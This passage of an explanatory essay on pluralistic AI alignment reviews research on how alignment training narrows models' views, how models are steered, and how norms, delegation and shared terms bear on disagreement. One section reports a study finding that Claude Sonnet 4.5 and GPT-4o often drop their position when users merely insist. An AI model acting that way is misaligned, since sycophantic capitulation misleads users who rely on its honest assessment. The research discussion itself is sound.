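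Early measurements mostly fitted this prediction. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared versions of LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 from before and after alignment training. They gave the models questions from an international opinion survey and a personality test, and compared the distribution of each model's answers with people's using the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the opinion survey, Gemma's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after training, and the larger LLaMA 2 model's rose from 0.37 to 0.53. By comparison, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26. GPT-3's distance from American respondents hardly changed, and on the personality test its later version was closer to people. But Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two GPT-3 versions were the same model before and after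 training.

Newer models had a related problem. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. The developers' own training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it increased accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. So the training had made the models worse at setting aside their own habits to follow someone else's, but not at learning from examples in general.

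The same paper proposes a remedy, which is to train a model on many sets of examples, each from one person or one source, and reward it for predicting the next example in the set. On data from new sources, the trained model usually matched the original model's accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. But the gains over the developers' versions were often small. For example, Gemma 3's accuracy in predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey rose from 40.4% to 42.6%.

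Dierking and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a disagreement at a time. The training questions were about everyday decisions in which the two possible actions express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, topics left out of the training. With more training, the models also got worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to.

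When steering failed, it was usually because the models could no longer identify which action expressed the value they were supposed to follow, rather than because they identified it and chose another. Training them only to identify it restored much of their ability to take either side and mostly left their default answers unchanged. A developer could therefore keep a firm default and still have a model that adapts to people who want something else. Dierking and colleagues also propose *stance-distribution matching*, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear and trains the model to maximize reward while staying close to those proportions. In their experiments, this brought the views closer to the chosen proportions.

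These results about methods are encouraging, but they don't show how the leading systems of 2026 behave. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, whereas developers combine many aims. Neither team tested the most capable models available.

### Disagreement within a conversation

Now suppose each of the 1,000 residents tells the chatbot what they think about eating meat, and it agrees with all of them. It tells 600 people that eating meat is fine, 300 that it depends on the animal's life, and 100 that it is always wrong. No resident has read an opinion they didn't already hold, yet an auditor who looked only at the totals would find a perfect match with the town's opinions.

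Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism depends on how a system handles disagreement with its user, and that matching a range of opinions isn't enough. They want a system to do three things. *Scoping* means admitting that a view is one of several. *Signalling* means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence. *Repair* means changing position in response to reasons, not pressure. For example, a chatbot that brings up farms in a discussion about eating meat has a reason to drop the point if the user says she eats only animals killed on the road, but not if she just tells it to stop lecturing her.

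Each reply under pressure gets a score that is the product of three numbers: scoping and signalling, which are each 0 or 1, and repair, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the reply holds firm and explains why. A reply that gets 0 on any of the three therefore scores 0 overall. The tests covered 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. In each one, the user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without giving any new argument.

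| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that had a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best on disputes about facts and worst on personal and professional questions, where they had less evidence to rely on. That is worrying because pluralism matters most when evidence can't settle the question. But Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and its figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The coders had to record unclear cases as giving in, and in a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so a model that moved towards it wasn't necessarily at fault.

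They also ask who decides what counts as a good reason. One coder might accept only published research, while another might also accept personal experience or a community's traditions. They suggest reporting a separate score for each standard, which would at least make the choice visible.

A chatbot that handled disagreement as proposed might be less popular. Research on sycophancy found that people often prefer to be agreed with, so some residents would be annoyed to keep hearing what the rest of the town thinks. They might still endorse the chatbot on reflection, just as people sometimes come to value a frank friend.

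### Norms in place of a common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, have a more basic objection. They think the various methods of pluralistic alignment all share the idea of collecting people's preferences and combining them into one choice. This fits methods that score an answer by adding up a panel's ratings, but it is less fair to steerable pluralism, which lets each user have a different answer.

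They start from the premise that societies work even though their members disagree deeply, because courts, legislatures and everyday norms keep conflicts under control. They therefore reject attempts to find a goal that everyone secretly shares, such as coherent extrapolated volition, their main example. They ask instead what is *appropriate*, which depends on the setting. A joke about a slaughterhouse might be appropriate from an assistant that helps comedians, but not from one that helps a nursery teacher. Between strangers, norms determine what is appropriate. A norm exists where people in a community generally approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite.

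They therefore recommend many systems instead of one. A company would supply a basic model with legal and safety protections, and communities would adapt copies of it to their own norms. A town's vegan society and its butchers' association could each have an assistant that talks about meat as its members do, so neither group would have to persuade the other about what a single chatbot should say.

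Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can still be wrong, since many societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also accept that an extremist social network could adapt a model to deny the Holocaust, and they see no single answer to whether the company behind the basic model should prevent this. Any protections the company built into the original apply to everyone who uses a copy, so there will still be winners and losers.

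In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws on the economics of delegation, in which a *principal* relies on an *agent* to act for them. The agent can fail the principal because its goals differ or because the principal can't check what it is doing. AI systems also have many principals, including developers, users and other people they affect. LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned only relative to particular principals, and only to some degree. He considers complete alignment with all of them "incoherent for sufficiently complex systems".

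The more people a system serves, the harder it is to find an answer they all accept. If each person finds 90% of possible answers acceptable, and people's objections are unrelated, only about 0.5% of answers will be acceptable to everyone in a group of 50. Real objections overlap, so the true share would usually be higher. "Incoherent" also seems too strong. If every resident is happy for the school canteen to label its meat, a system that prints the labels is aligned with all of them on that point. LaCroix's argument better supports his more cautious claim that alignment gets harder as a system does more things in more places for more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easier to align because its task is narrow and few people disagree about it.

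### Whether people would endorse a pluralistic system

Suppose the town's chatbot is perfectly steerable. Vera, one of the 100 residents who think eating meat is always wrong, asks it for vegan recipes, her neighbour asks for a veal recipe, and both get good answers. Vera endorses her own conversations, but she sees the chatbot as an accomplice to killing and rejects what it does as a whole. Steerability can't resolve her objection, because it also makes the chatbot useful to her neighbour. Like Prude, who cared about what Lewd read, Vera has wishes about other people's lives, and a system can't satisfy those wishes by serving each person separately.

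Personalised assistants therefore do not address the hardest part of toleration. Leibo and colleagues point out that a society can fairly easily tolerate one odd person and that person's odd assistant. It is much harder to get a large group to tolerate a smaller group whose way of life it finds unacceptable.

All three forms need to exclude the worst views. Otherwise, the steerable chatbot will argue for anything and the distributional one will repeat hateful opinions as often as people hold them. But people also disagree about which views to exclude, so a limit may not win them over. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whose Overton window a test measures depends on who judges which views are reasonable. Vera's view might seem absurd to judges from a cattle-farming district but obvious to judges from a Jain community.

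Popularity is a poor guide too. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) observes that a discriminatory policy might have strong public support and still be unjust. Requiring a minimum level of support would also have excluded opponents of slavery when they were few. Neuman concludes that there is no neutral way to decide whether a hateful or authoritarian position should have a voice and, if so, whether it should have as much influence as the others.

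We might try a principle of reciprocity, on which a view is unreasonable if the people who hold it would deny others a freedom they claim for themselves. This excludes someone who wants free speech only for his own religion. It also seems to exclude Vera if she wants to ban meat, since she would restrict her neighbours' freedom to eat as they choose. But she would reply that her neighbours are denying freedom to animals. We can't apply the principle here without first deciding whether animals count as others, which is what the town disagrees about. Reciprocity is still a better limit than popularity, because it protects small groups, but Vera has no reason to regard it as neutral.

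### Accepting terms without liking results

The best reply is that people don't have to approve of every result if they can accept the terms on which they live together. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of *incompletely theorized agreements*. Sunstein observed that people can often agree on a particular decision when they disagree about the reasons for it. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. Some residents want quiet and others want to prevent accidents, but all would let in an ambulance. An overlapping consensus, by contrast, is an agreement about principles.

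The school canteen could reach a similar agreement by labelling its meat and always offering a vegan meal. Vera supports this because fewer animals will die. Her neighbour supports it because he can still eat sausages, and the 300 residents in between like to know how the animals lived. Caputo suggests deliberately looking for such agreements. An AI system would generate concrete cases for each principle people propose, and researchers would look for cases that people with different principles decide the same way. The proposal is sensible but untested, and Caputo warns that a model may mostly produce typical cases and miss the unusual ones that cause arguments.

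Accepting the terms is also different from putting up with them. Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can function if the people who lose its collective decisions either regard the system as legitimate or can't escape its institutions. Vera might keep using the chatbot only because her employer requires it. The town would be peaceful, but her silence wouldn't mean that she endorsed the terms.

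Shared terms work best when people can have different results side by side, as with recipes. Otherwise, they can sometimes take turns. If the town holds ten public feasts a year, it could serve ordinary meat at six, meat from animals that lived well at three, and no meat at one. When one decision applies to everybody, such as whether to allow a slaughterhouse, the losing side may still accept it because they can campaign to reverse it next year.

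None of this is possible when there is one irreversible choice for everyone. Suppose a public health agency's AI system can release a genetic modification that would wipe out a malaria-spreading mosquito species. Of the people affected, 60% want to release it, 30% want more tests, and 10% believe that humans have no right to eliminate a species. The system can't give each group its own result, and there will be no second turn. An Overton system could set out the three positions, and a steerable one could argue well for each, but neither would settle what the agency should do. A distributional system that acted on its answer would in effect choose by lottery, with a 10% chance of following the smallest group.

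Waiting would keep the other options open, but as with a long reflection, people would die in the meantime, and nobody could reverse those deaths either.
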